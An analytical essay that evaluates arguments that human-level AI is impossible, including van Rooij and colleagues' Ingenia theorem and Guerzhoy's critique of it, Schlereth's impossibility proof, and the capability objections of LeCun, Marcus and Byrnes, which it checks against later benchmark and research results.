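
### Benchmarks and a prediction

Landgrebe and Smith's forecasts about particular tasks have held up poorly. In *There is no Artificial General Intelligence* (2019), they argued that AGI requires human dialogue, which no machine could master, partly because nobody could ever collect enough examples to train one. In 2021 they observed that chatbots still couldn't smoothly book a room or a flight, and said that a model trained on recorded conversations would soon fail in a way no human would. By 2025, judges in short chats were taking GPT-4.5 for a human more often than not. This doesn't refute them, because a short chat isn't dialogue "in its full generality".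 But if the shortage of examples were as serious as they thought, it should have stopped language models long before they reached this point.

In 2026 Landgrebe and Smith mostly question the tests, and some of their criticisms are good. SWE-bench consists of 2,294 real programming problems from public software projects, and top systems were scoring close to 80% on a smaller set that people had checked. In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on that set because of contamination: the problems or their answers had appeared in models' training data (OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*). According to Landgrebe and Smith, OpenAI's staff had examined 138 problems that a strong model kept failing and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. But some of those flaws were tests that rejected correct programs, which would make a model look worse than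 it was.

Landgrebe and Smith contrast these scores with the score of about 23% that leading models got on a newer test, SWE-bench Pro, when it came out. They fairly note that its tasks are also harder. They don't mention that, according to OpenAI, scores on the public part of the test rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. The rise may overstate the improvement, because public problems can leak into training data and OpenAI has since checked this test for flaws as well. Even so, models did not stay limited to their low initial scores.

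They concede that none of this proves their thesis, because an unreliable test can't show whether a claim is true.

Landgrebe and Smith predict that machines will fail if testers keep renewing their tasks, leave those tasks out of training and prevent developers from optimising for them. Their reason is that machines can't cope with "token sequences that are absent from their training material". (A token is a word or part of a word.) Taken literally, this is false, since almost any long paragraph a user types is a sequence the model has never seen. They presumably mean new kinds of problem. If so, the rise in scores on the unfamiliar puzzles of ARC-AGI-2 is evidence against them, though not decisive, because developers knew what kind of puzzle to expect.

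Their own view may rule out a decisive result. In the same discussion, they say they are confident that nobody can design a test of this reliability that doesn't become a target for optimisation. They could count every failure as support for their argument and attribute every success to optimisation, unless they agreed beforehand to accept the result of a particular test.

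## The attempted proof that human-like intelligence cannot be learned from data

Unlike an appeal to the unknown, a proof of impossibility would give the critics an argument from stated premises whose steps other people can check. A doubter would have to reject a particular premise or find a faulty step. Landgrebe and Smith say that mathematics rules out AGI but offer no such proof. Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) offer one in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*.

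They grant that thinking is a form of computation, which means that some program would behave as people do. But they argue, without relying on biology, that nobody could find such a program by learning from data in a realistic amount of time. AGI would then be possible in principle but not in practice. They illustrate this with the philosopher Jerry Fodor's remark that flying pigs are possible in principle too.

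### Dr Ingenia's task

In their thought experiment, an engineer named Dr Ingenia wants to build human-like AI by machine learning and works under far better conditions than any real engineer. Ingenia can collect error-free, unbiased examples of situations paired with what people do in them. Ingenia can also use any learning method, including ones not yet invented, and knows that a suitable program exists.

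To make this precise, van Rooij and colleagues write each situation s as a string of n ones and zeros, so n measures how complicated situations can get. B is the set of all possible behaviours, and Bₛ contains the ones that a human might show in situation s. Ingenia draws examples from a distribution D, which determines how often each pairing of situation and behaviour turns up. The problem, which they call AI-by-Learning, is to find a program A, no longer than some limit K, for which

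Pr[A(s) ∈ Bₛ] ≥ |Bₛ|/|B| + ε(n)

The left side is the probability that the program does something human-like. The fraction on the right is the probability of doing so by guessing. If there are 1,024 possible behaviours and four of them are human-like, guessing works about 0.4% of the time, and the program has to beat that by a margin ε(n). The margin can be tiny, and it may shrink as situations get more complicated, as long as it shrinks no faster than something like 1/n². Ingenia's method needs only a similarly small chance of producing such a program.

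The standard for success is deliberately low. The argument is that if Ingenia can't meet it, real engineers, who have messy data and more ambitious goals, can't succeed either.

### Intractable problems and reductions

Computer scientists call a problem tractable if some method solves every case in a time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's size n, such as n² or n³. A problem is intractable if every method needs time that grows faster than that, such as 2ⁿ. When n is 100, n² is 10,000 steps, which a computer finishes at once. But 2¹⁰⁰ is about 10³⁰ steps, which would take a computer doing a billion steps a second about 40 trillion years. In the same time, a computer twice as fast could only handle an n of 101.

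It is very hard to prove directly that no fast method exists for a problem, so researchers usually show that a fast method for it would also solve an older problem they already believe to be hard. This is called a reduction.

Suppose we knew that multiplying was hard, and someone claimed to have a machine that squares numbers quickly. We could use the machine to multiply, because ab = [(a + b)² − a² − b²] / 2. For 7 and 5, that gives (144 − 49 − 25) / 2 = 35. A fast squaring machine would therefore make multiplication fast, so if multiplication really were hard, the machine couldn't exist. (Multiplication is easy, of course, but the logic is the same.)

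Van Rooij and colleagues use an older problem called Perfect-vs-Chance. You get a supply of examples, each a string of ones and zeros labeled 0 or 1. You are guaranteed that either a short, fast program predicts the label perfectly or no short program does noticeably better than a coin toss, and you have to say which is true.

Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that telling these possibilities apart is NP-hard, even though they are so different. This means that a fast method for doing it would yield a fast method for every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly. Most computer scientists believe that no such method exists, an assumption closely related to the conjecture that P ≠ NP. Nobody has proved this assumption, so the result about AI is conditional on it too.

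### The Ingenia theorem

Now suppose that Ingenia had a fast method, M, for AI-by-Learning. Anyone could use it on Perfect-vs-Chance as follows:

1. Treat the strings as situations and the labels as behaviours, and give examples to M.
2. Test the program that M produces on fresh examples.
3. Repeat this many times, since M may often fail, and keep the best program.
4. If the best program clearly beats a coin toss, answer "perfect". If not, answer "chance".

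M will very probably produce at least one program that beats chance if a perfect program exists, and it can't produce one if no short program can beat chance. The procedure would therefore solve Perfect-vs-Chance quickly. That is supposed to be impossible, so M can't exist. Van Rooij and colleagues call this the Ingenia theorem.

They conclude from their argument that any system engineers build in the next few decades will be a "decoy", which looks human-like only until someone tests it properly. They say the same of a system with just one broad human capacity, such as language or reasoning. They argue that dividing the work wouldn't help either, because engineers who could quickly build and assemble all the parts of a mind could quickly build the whole.

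They also say that AI will remain "wrong in exponentially many situations" however much it improves. But even a highly accurate program can fit that description. A hundred ones and zeros can describe about 10³⁰ situations, so a program that was right in 99% of them would still be wrong in about 10²⁸.

### Whose behaviour is in the data?

The computer scientist Michael Guerzhoy accepts that the older problem is hard but denies that this has any bearing on human-like AI. In *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (2024), Guerzhoy argues that the proof uses the letter D for two different things. When van Rooij and colleagues introduce Ingenia's task, D is the distribution of human behaviour. In the reduction, D is whatever distribution Perfect-vs-Chance supplies, and the only restriction is that a computer must be able to sample from it efficiently.

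M might therefore be excellent at learning human behaviour and still fail on the data it receives in the reduction. Similarly, the fact that no child could learn to read a military cipher by looking at encrypted messages is no reason to doubt that children can learn any human language by hearing people speak it.

Human behaviour has a great deal of structure that a learner can use. Chess players make legal moves, for example, and writers rarely produce strings of random letters. A computer can easily generate data that has no such structure. Guerzhoy mentions cryptographic hash functions, which scramble their input so thoroughly that nobody can feasibly recover it from the output.

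The appendix to the proof does require M to work "regardless of the distribution". Guerzhoy agrees that the proof can work with this requirement. But then it shows only that no fast method can learn every efficiently computable rule from examples, which computer scientists have known since the 1980s. People can't learn every such rule, and an AGI wouldn't need to.

Guerzhoy also shows that the same reasoning would prove something false. ImageNet is a large collection of photographs labelled by what they show. If you replace "human behaviour" with "ImageNet labels" throughout the proof, the mathematics stays the same, because no step uses any fact about human behaviour. The proof would then imply that learning to label the photographs is intractable, but Alex Krizhevsky and his colleagues trained a neural network to do it in 2012.

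A defender could object that these photographs have a limited size, whereas intractability is about what happens as inputs grow. Guerzhoy's other example avoids this objection. Learning to tell dark pictures from bright ones, by whether their average brightness is below 128 on a scale from 0 to 255, is easy for pictures of any size. The argument would imply that this task is intractable too.

The low standard is also awkward for van Rooij and colleagues, because existing models seem to have met it already if D means the way people respond to written text. A page of 2,000 characters takes up about 16,000 ones and zeros, so n is not small. A random string is almost never a sensible reply to such a page, while a language model's reply often is. Van Rooij and colleagues say that today's systems fail to meet even this low standard, and that anyone who finds an AI very human-like isn't testing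 it critically enough. More critical tests may well reveal differences from people, but the standard only requires doing a little better than chance. They could reply that the advantage will disappear in more complicated situations. That would be a prediction about human behaviour, which the theorem can't support unless it contains some information about that behaviour.

### Hard problems with easy cases

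Guerzhoy compares the mistake to a confusion about satisfiability (SAT), a standard problem in computer science. The task is to find out whether a list of rules about statements that can each be true or false can all hold at once. For example, the rules might concern who comes to a dinner party.

The problem is tractable if every rule mentions at most two guests, such as "Ann or Bob must come." This version is called 2-SAT. If Ann stays away, Bob has to come. If another rule says that Bob and Carol can't both come, Carol has to stay away. Each decision forces the next, so a computer can follow the chain until it reaches a contradiction or no more decisions are forced.

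If a rule says "Ann, Bob or Carol must come" and Ann is absent, there is still a choice between Bob and Carol. A computer may have to try both options, then do the same at the next such rule, so the number of combinations can double each time. SAT in general is NP-complete, which puts it among the hardest problems whose solutions are quick to check. But a particular list of rules isn't necessarily hard just because SAT is, since every rule on it might mention only two guests, and such lists can be solved quickly.

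The Ingenia theorem is a worst-case result. It shows that for any fast learning method there is some distribution on which the method fails, but it doesn't show that human behaviour is such a distribution. Guerzhoy says that nobody has proved whether human behaviour is one of these hard cases or an easy one.

This also undermines the claim that Ingenia's ideal conditions make the theorem a lower bound on the difficulty of real AI. Perfect data and a low standard for success make Ingenia's task easier than a real engineer's, but having to succeed on every distribution makes it harder, so the task is not necessarily easier overall.

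The forum post *10 quick takes about AGI* goes further and says that complexity theory sets no practical bounds on AI at all, because its results mainly concern "deterministic, fully general solutions". That is a little unfair to the Ingenia theorem, which also covers randomized methods that succeed only slightly more often than chance. But the theorem does concern fully general solutions, which matters a lot in practice. Computational Complexity's *Respect the P v NP Problem* (2026) says that AI and other advances have brought most of the good consequences people expected from P = NP, while leaving codes unbroken. We should expect this if the problems people care about usually have structure that a computer can exploit, and codes are designed to lack it.

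### What a repaired proof would need

Repairing the proof would first require defining "human-like" precisely and describing the distribution of human behaviour mathematically. Guerzhoy considers the reply that human behaviour is "almost" arbitrary, which would let the proof work largely unchanged. He thinks a demonstration of this would be very interesting, but van Rooij and colleagues don't provide one. They treat it as significant that the distribution D must be easy for a computer to sample, but this condition also allows data that no human would produce, including gibberish.

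Another possible repair relies on people's ability to follow instructions. If a person with pen and paper can carry out any algorithm, then human behaviour includes the output of algorithms that nobody can learn from examples. Guerzhoy replies that it matters whether the data include the working on the paper. Learning may become much easier if they do, but if they don't, the task may be impossible for a trivial reason. For instance, if a message is encrypted with a one-time pad, a random key used only once, nobody without the key can predict the encrypted message, however intelligent they are. People may also only carry out algorithms close to known ones, in which case a learner could find the code for those algorithms in its training data.

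A repaired proof would also have to deal with inductive bias, which is a learning method's tendency to prefer some patterns over others that fit the data equally well. Someone who sees 2, 4, 6 will probably guess 8, although infinitely many other rules fit those numbers and give a different answer. No bias is best for every possible problem, but some suit particular problems very well. The network that learned ImageNet applied the same small pattern detectors to every part of a picture, which works because an ear looks much the same in the left corner as in the right. To establish that human-like AI is unlearnable, the proof would have to show that no feasible method has a bias that suits human behaviour. Guerzhoy accepts that we may never find such a method, but says nobody has proved that we can't.

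The existence of human beings counts against the broader claim that remaking human-level minds is intractable. Guerzhoy (2026), in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, points out that a physical process on Earth produced creatures that use language. If producing such creatures is intractable unless P = NP, then either P = NP or our existence is an exponentially unlikely accident. Guerzhoy would sooner doubt that P ≠ NP than accept such an accident. A simpler response is to doubt that the task was intractable. This argument doesn't apply to the theorem itself, because evolution didn't work by learning from examples of human behaviour.

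*Computational Brain & Behavior*, which had published the proof, published Guerzhoy's critique in 2026. Iris van Rooij and Olivia Guest have continued to present the theorem as established, in a 2025 preprint and the journal article that followed in 2026. In the article, they write that the sun will die out before machine learning produces AGI. They don't answer Guerzhoy's objection in the main text, but they add that existing computational models of capacities such as reasoning and planning either cover a narrow range of situations or are intractable. The limits of the models researchers have come up with so far can't show that no better one exists.

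The article also warns against treating AI systems as explanations of the mind. Radboud University reports that the researchers compared these systems to tide tables, which predicted high water long before anyone understood what caused it. The comparison is a good one for scientists who want to understand thinking, but a ship's captain can use a tide table without knowing what causes the tides.

Guerzhoy criticizes the argument, but he thinks van Rooij and colleagues were right to write it as a proof, because that allowed him to find the step that fails.

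### The infinite choice barrier

Guerzhoy's ImageNet example suggests two questions to ask about any claimed proof that AGI is impossible. Does it define AGI so strictly that people wouldn't qualify? Would the same reasoning rule out people or machines that already exist?

In *The Infinite Choice Barrier* (2025), Max Schlereth argues that AGI is "provably impossible". He defines AGI as an algorithm that performs every cognitive task at least as well as a human. His central theorem is that for any program and any size of error, there is some problem on which the program's answer is at least that far from the best possible one. This is a much more demanding standard than human performance. Even if the theorem were true, it would not stop a program from matching people, who are often a long way from the best possible answer. Schlereth himself says that humans who decide such problems may be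 wrong.

Schlereth's proof doesn't work. It relies on Rice's theorem, which says that no program can tell, for every program, whether its behaviour has a given property (unless all programs have the property or none do). Schlereth applies this to the property of giving near-perfect answers and concludes that no program has it. But many programs can have a property even if no program can check every program for it. For example, it's easy to write a program that always prints zero, even though no program can determine, for every program, whether it always prints zero.

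His assumptions also allow a counterexample. He requires a set of problems that no procedure can list completely, and the set of all programs that never stop running qualifies. If the problem is to say whether the text of each program in that set has an even number of characters, a short program can get every answer right by counting the characters.

*The Relativity of AGI* draws a more careful conclusion from similar mathematics. It argues that no computable procedure can correctly judge, for every system, whether it is an AGI. This limits what tests can do, but it doesn't prevent anyone from building an AGI, and a test may still judge some systems correctly.

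Schlereth also argues that a program works with a finite set of symbols and so can't form a concept that lies outside them. He says an AI trained only on Newtonian physics couldn't discover relativity. But English has only 26 letters, and people have used them to express a great many new ideas. Einstein also knew of results about light and electromagnetism that didn't fit Newton's physics, so a fair comparison would include those results in the AI's training data.

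Schlereth also argues that when extreme events are common enough, averages become infinite and learning is impossible. Suppose the chance that a loss exceeds x pounds is 1/x, for every x above 1. The average loss is then infinite, but half of all losses are below £2, and a program could learn that from a modest number of examples. If people can make sensible decisions about such risks, they must be using something other than the average, and a program can use it too.

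ICBTheory (2025) argues in a later instalment, *AGI Is Mathematically Impossible (3)*, that most real problems have no description shorter than the problem itself, so nobody can generalise from them. People would face the same difficulty, and the post's claim that "general intelligence—especially AGI" is impossible under certain conditions seems to include human intelligence.

Schlereth tries to exempt people by saying that they sometimes get past these limits in ways that "appear non-algorithmic", but he doesn't identify what lets them do it. Penrose's argument from Gödel's theorem depends on a similar exemption for human mathematicians. By contrast, *A Non-Formulable Theorem* (2026), which applies Gödel's result to language models, accepts that human reasoning has the same limit if modelled as a finite formal system. A limit that applies equally to people and machines is no reason to think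 that machines can't match people.

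## Capacities said to be missing from current AI, and what later systems did

Several well-known critics point to things that people do and current AI doesn't, without appealing to biology or to a limit on every possible program. Yann LeCun says AI doesn't understand the physical world, Gary Marcus says it can't reason reliably with symbols, and the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes says language models can't keep learning after training the way people do. A November 2025 essay on the Effective Altruism Forum says current AI learns far too slowly.

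These critics all think computers could one day have the missing capacity. They object to language models or current training methods, not to digital machines in general. Each claim also implies that current systems will fail at something specific, so we can compare it with what later systems did.

### LeCun and the physical world

LeCun, who won the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, left Meta to found AMI Labs. He raised a reported $1bn to build "world models", according to *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026). A world model predicts what will happen next in a system's surroundings, including the effects of the system's own actions. The system can then plan by comparing the likely results of different actions.

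LeCun often supports his case with a calculation. By the age of four, a child has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and the optic nerves carry roughly two million bytes a second:

16,000 × 3,600 × 2,000,000 ≈ 1.2 × 10¹⁴ bytes

That is about as much data as all the text used to train a large language model, which would take a person more than a hundred thousand years to read. In November 2026 he was still saying that training on text alone will never produce human-level intelligence, according to the Chinese news report *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练AI永远无法达到人类水平智能* (新浪网, 2026).

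The calculation shows that children receive a lot of data, but not that they need it. Most of what the eyes send is nearly the same as what they sent a moment earlier, and children born blind grow up intelligent without any of it. The conclusion also doesn't cover models that train on images and video as well as text.

One of LeCun's earlier predictions was easier to check. In a January 2022 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, he said that no text explains that pushing a table also moves an object on it, so even a "GPT-5000" would never learn this from text. Within about a year, chatbots were correctly answering questions about situations like this. Either people had written down more everyday physics than he thought, or the models had inferred what was left out.

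By October 2026, Yann LeCun was choosing examples that no chatbot could refute, because they involved physical tasks. 凤凰网's *“AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* (2026) reports that he praised language models' performance in programming and mathematics, which he thinks involve predictable sequences. But he pointed out that no robot can do a job without being trained for it, and that nobody has built a "Level 5" car, one that can drive itself anywhere a person could, even though a teenager learns to drive in a few hours of practice.

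LeCun is right about this. Driverless taxis work only in cities their operators have prepared for. Household robots are further behind, and nobody has shown one that can do ordinary housework in an unfamiliar home. The reason for the delay is less clear. Robots may lack a world model, but they also have clumsy hands and far less training data than chatbots. The teenager in LeCun's comparison has also had sixteen years to learn how objects move.

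The best evidence for LeCun's diagnosis would be a system built his way that succeeded where others fail. *Yann LeCun tient peut-être la preuve* (Cadot, 2026) describes a study that LeCun and Randall Balestriero posted on 29 October. They say that a small model, well supplied with data, formed a better picture of the world than a language model 660 times its size. This suggests that the kind of training matters as well as the amount, though the result falls far short of a robot that can tidy a kitchen.

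LeCun doesn't think machines will stop short of human ability. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026), which he co-wrote, rejects AGI as a goal because humans aren't general either. Even Magnus Carlsen, often called the greatest chess player ever, is bad at chess by a computer's standards. The paper proposes measuring how quickly a system learns new tasks instead, and calls for systems that learn to exceed people at anything important that people can do.

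### Marcus and symbols

Marcus has argued for years that AI needs to combine neural networks with the symbolic methods of older programs, which apply explicit rules to explicit statements. For example, a network might recognise the pieces in a photograph of a chessboard, and a symbolic program could then work out the legal moves. *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic* (Belle and Marcus, 2026) calls such combinations the most promising route to AI that reasons robustly. Axios' *Gary Marcus says LLMs are a "dress rehearsal" for AGI* (2025) reports his view that language models lack world models and will probably never deliver what their developers promised, but that AGI could.

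Like Marcus, LeCun wants world models, but he doesn't want Marcus's symbols. He has called the neurosymbolic approach "incompatible" with the way neural networks learn, Scientific American reports. Richard Sutton, another Turing Award winner, thinks that adding a hand-made symbolic part is "probably a mistake". The three agree that language models lack something but disagree about what it is.

The puzzle games in ARC-AGI-3 test something close to what Marcus and LeCun say is missing. ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* explains that the two earlier versions measured "passive" intelligence, whereas this one requires a system to adapt, as it plays, to an environment it has never seen. The player isn't told the rules or the goal, so it has to explore, work out how the game behaves and then plan. When ARC Prize launched the test in March 2026, people could solve every environment, while leading AI models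 scored under 1%.

The scores rose very fast. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* records that GPT-6 Astra got 62.7% in September, at a cost of $26,000, using the standard harness. A harness is the software that connects a model to the game, and the standard one lets the model carry forward notes it chooses to keep. With a harness adapted for OpenAI's models, the score was 99.9%. In November GPT-6.2 Astra reached 70.3% on the standard harness and 100% on the adapted one. According to TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026), it was the first model to get full marks, although users were complaining about its flaws in other work.

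Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, attributes the higher September score to OpenAI's harness software. The gap between the two scores is large and matters if the question is what a network can do with little help. But the lower score was more than sixty times what any leading model had scored six months earlier. And if testers judge the whole system, as Burnell and colleagues recommend, the harness counts as part of it. Constantin also reports that ARC Prize revised five of its figures after the launch, so I wouldn't rely much on the last decimal place.

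ARC Prize found that Astra kept a compact symbolic record of each game, including the current level, the lengths of the moving parts and what each control did. Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, calls this "extraordinarily vindicating". He adds that nobody knows how robust the ability is, and he still expects plenty of failures on open-ended real-world tasks.

Whether Astra proves Marcus right depends on where the symbols came from. If OpenAI built in a separate symbolic component, Marcus was right that a network wasn't enough. If the network learned to write useful notes during training, he was right that the task requires symbols but wrong that networks need help to produce them. Outsiders can't yet tell which happened because, as Marcus himself complains, they don't know how the system works.

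ARC Prize's annual competition may give a clearer answer, because winners have to publish their programs. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that the top entry on the private ARC-AGI-2 test scored 91.25%, up from 24.03% the year before. He attributes the year's gains to symbolic reasoning and to "test-time adaptation", in which a system adjusts itself to a puzzle while solving it. Researchers can remove either part from a winning program and see how much worse it does.

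### "The Illusion of Thinking"

In June 2025 Parshin Shojaee and colleagues at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking*, which many people took as proof that AI models can't really reason. They tested models that write out a long chain of intermediate steps before answering. The tests used four puzzles that could be made gradually harder. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so ten disks need 1,023.

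On the easiest puzzles, ordinary models did as well as the reasoning models or better. The reasoning models did better on puzzles of medium difficulty, but both kinds scored zero on the hardest ones. Near the difficulty at which their scores fell to zero, the reasoning models also began to write less, even though they had room to write more. Giving them the procedure for solving the Tower of Hanoi hardly helped.

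Alex Lawsen replied within days in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, which he wrote with an AI model and later described as partly a joke. But some of its objections were good. Some larger versions of another puzzle, about getting pairs of people across a river, had no solution, and the study counted the models as failing them. The longest Hanoi solutions were also too long for the models to write out. When Lawsen asked instead for a short program that would print the moves, the models produced one.

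The objection about length explains failures with fifteen disks, which take 32,767 moves, but the models were already failing at around eight to ten. Iñaki Dellibarda Varela and colleagues repeated part of the study in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) and found that models could solve river crossings with more than a hundred pairs, as long as a solution existed. But the models still had trouble at about eight disks in the Tower of Hanoi, even when they worked through it in stages.

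A sudden collapse doesn't have to mean that the model has no idea how to solve the puzzle. Suppose a model gets each move right 99% of the time, and one mistake ruins the answer. Its chance of a perfect solution is 0.99 multiplied by itself once for every move:

- 5 disks (31 moves): 73%
- 7 disks (127 moves): 28%
- 10 disks (1,023 moves): about 1 in 30,000

The model is equally good at every move, but its ability seems to drop sharply on a graph of finished puzzles. The calculation assumes that mistakes are independent, which real ones aren't, and it doesn't explain why the models wrote less as the puzzles got harder. But it does suggest that catching mistakes as they happen would help.

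In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025), Elliot Meyerson and colleagues gave a language model the strategy for the Tower of Hanoi, asked it for one move at a time and took a vote among several answers before each move. The system solved the puzzle with twenty disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without a mistake. People had supplied the strategy and divided up the work, so this isn't evidence that the model could have planned the solution alone. But the system used the same kind of model as before and avoided the failure that had impressed people most.

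The problem hasn't gone away in robotics. Marcus's *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI* describes a Tufts University study of models that control robots from images and instructions. The models solved small versions of the Tower of Hanoi but failed as the researchers added rings. A hybrid with a symbolic planner generalised better. This is good evidence for adding a planner to this sort of robot, and the planner runs on an ordinary computer.

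### Learning from little experience

The Effective Altruism Forum essay *AI won't achieve general intelligence through scaling* defines general intelligence partly by speed of learning. Its main example is AlphaStar, a DeepMind program that reached the top league of the strategy game StarCraft II. AlphaStar started by imitating human games and then played against itself for the equivalent of 60,000 years. The essay assumes a generous 23 years of practice for a human professional, which means the human learns more than 2,500 times faster. Some top players also thought they had learned to beat AlphaStar by playing it repeatedly, while the program stayed the same.

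The essay argues that giving the machine 2,500 times as much practice won't work, because for many skills nobody has the data. There are very few recordings of psychotherapy sessions, for example, and more computing power won't produce any. The essay also cites an estimate by the philosopher Toby Ord that scaling up one kind of training by as much again would take five times the electricity the world generates in a year. It accepts that new ideas, perhaps even within deep learning, could one day solve the problem.

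The comparison with AlphaStar is a little unfair. A person who takes up StarCraft already knows what an enemy is and has probably used a mouse, whereas AlphaStar had to learn everything from the game. A fairer test would measure how quickly a model that has finished its general training learns something new. ARC-AGI-3 does this by comparing how many actions a model needs with how many people need. ARC Prize says Astra beat human performance on 96% of the levels. These are small games, and Astra's developers knew what sort of game to expect, but on this evidence a trained model can learn some new things as quickly as a person.

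Nobody has shown that a machine can learn what a person does from as little experience as a person gets in a lifetime. Language models still need far more words than any child hears, and driverless cars have needed millions of miles of practice. This may not matter much for a skill that a company can teach once and copy to every machine, but it matters a great deal for psychotherapy and any other job where the data don't exist.

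The essay also asks why language models had never produced a correct new idea in any academic field, despite having access to almost all written knowledge. It expresses doubt that a million times more data and computing power would change this.

The first clear answer came about six months later, in May 2026, when OpenAI announced that one of its models had disproved the unit distance conjecture (Schneier 2026, *No, AI Doesn’t Mean the End of Mathematics*). The conjecture is about how many pairs of dots can be exactly one inch apart when you draw a given number of dots on a sheet of paper. The mathematician Paul Erdős had guessed that the number of pairs grows only very slightly faster than the number of dots, and for eighty years nobody could prove him wrong.

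Schneier was impressed, but in August he still thought that AI models were "nowhere near as capable as experienced academic mathematicians". One of his examples was an attempt by Anthropic's Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers that was perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. AI helped to prove it in November 2026.

Benchmark scores rose too. FrontierMath is a collection of very hard, unpublished math problems that the research group Epoch AI introduced in November 2024, when the best models solved under 2% of them. The mathematician Terence Tao expected that AI would not solve the hardest ones for at least several years. By September 2026 models had reached 94%, according to Benjamin Todd's *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026).

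Mathematics suits AI because a computer can often check the answer, so success there doesn't guarantee success in, say, history. But the essay's claim covered every technical and academic field, and mathematics isn't the only exception. AI has also helped find previously unknown security flaws in software, which are new discoveries, though modest ones. *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) found that reports of security flaws had risen sharply in 2026, and that AI had contributed to most of the extra reports for two widely used programs, cURL and OpenSSL.

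This shows that within a year, engineers could supply whatever the models of 2025 lacked on the same kind of hardware, though it does not prove that scale alone was enough.

### Byrnes and learning on the job

A new employee gets better in the first few months on the job, but a language model mostly doesn't. Oxford AIGI's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) explains that developers freeze a model's network before releasing it, so it learns nothing from its users. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* quotes the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who calls this lack of learning a "huge huge problem" that will take more than a few years to solve. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, suspected the problem was easier than it looks, and his colleague Sholto Douglas predicted a satisfying solution in 2026.

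In *You can’t imitation-learn how to continual-learn*, Byrnes (2026) gives a reason to think that continual learning is hard to acquire through imitation. When someone studies a subject for months, the connections in her brain keep changing. A frozen model that has learned to imitate people would have to reproduce the effect of those changes without changing its own connections.

Byrnes explains the difficulty with a thought experiment in the discussion below the post. Suppose someone removes every trace of linear algebra, the mathematics of matrices, from a language model's training data. They then give the trained model a pile of linear algebra textbooks and ask it hard questions that the books don't answer. Byrnes predicts that the model will fail.

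A model chooses each word by passing the text through a fixed number of layers, each building on the one below. Understanding eigenvectors requires understanding matrix multiplication, which in turn requires knowing what a matrix is. Byrnes thinks linear algebra has more of these steps than a model has layers. The model can write notes, but it starts again at the bottom layer for the next word, and the notes only add to the text it doesn't understand.

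A commenter replies that notes let a model take any number of steps, because each pass through the layers can use what the previous one wrote. The commenter adds that the model might find an explanation of matrices that it can grasp immediately, and that training could reward it for writing notes that work. Byrnes answers that textbooks already contain good explanations.

I think the commenter is right that the number of layers doesn't set a limit by itself. But we still don't know whether a model could write good enough notes, and Byrnes says that nobody has done the experiment. Training a large model from scratch to find out would be expensive. A cheaper test would be to invent a new branch of mathematics, with concepts that depend on one another in the same way, and see how far an existing model gets with the textbook.

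In the meantime, developers mostly rely on written notes. *Prosaic Continual Learning* expects these to become quite useful in 2026 and 2027, and finds that newer models handle them better. Kimi K2.5 kept bringing up a stored note about an apple when it wasn't relevant, while Claude ignored it. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* compares a model that forgets everything at the end of a conversation to a person with amnesia, but argues that methods for updating the network itself may be closer than people assume. For example, researchers at Sakana AI have trained a network that reads a document and immediately produces a small update to a language model. Byrnes doesn't count this as real continual learning.

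The deadline for Douglas's prediction is a few weeks away. So far, nobody has shown a leading model that gets steadily better at a job over many months by changing its own network.

Byrnes warns readers not to conclude from this argument that language models can't reach superintelligence. He does believe they can't, and in *Foom & Doom 1* (Byrnes, 2025) he predicts that they will never start a company and build it up to $1 billion a year in revenue without human help, whatever developers add to them. No model has done this yet. However, he thinks a different learning algorithm, closer to the one in the human brain, could reach human level on something like a single gaming graphics card.

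Byrnes argued in 2025 that such an algorithm could exist even though nobody had found it. He pointed out that nobody had proved the Riemann hypothesis either, despite a million-dollar prize, and that its proof might still turn out to be simple. The hypothesis has since been proved with the help of AI. This doesn't weaken his argument that important ideas can go undiscovered for a long time, but it makes it harder to share his confidence that language models will be no more than a useful tool in finding the next one.

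### How the claims have fared

The table below covers claims by prominent critics of AI who named a capacity and implied a failure that people could observe. It includes claims that still stand and one that nobody has tested, because collecting only the critics' worst predictions would easily make them look foolish. The table isn't a random sample, so we can't use it to estimate what proportion of such claims turn out to be wrong.

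| Claim | Date | Implied failure | Result by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeCun: text can't teach everyday physics | January 2022 | No text model will know that objects move with the table they are on | Refuted within about a year |
| Apple study: reasoning collapses on hard puzzles | June 2025 | Models can't solve the Tower of Hanoi beyond about ten disks | A system solved it with twenty, given the strategy; robot models still struggle |
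| Byrnes: language models are the wrong kind of algorithm | June 2025 | None will build a $1 billion-a-year company unaided | Stands |
| EA Forum essay: language models can't generalise | November 2025 | No correct, novel ideas, perhaps even with vastly more scale | Refuted in May 2026 |
| EA Forum essay: AI learns too slowly | November 2025 | AI can't adapt to new situations from little data | Refuted for small games; stands for most real work |
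| Marcus: language models lack world models | December 2025 | They can't reliably model unfamiliar situations | Astra did so in games; nobody knows how robustly |
| Byrnes: frozen models can't truly keep learning | March 2026 | A model can't master a new field from textbooks alone | Untested |
| LeCun: AI doesn't understand the physical world | October 2026 | No robot does new jobs untrained; no car drives everywhere | Stands |

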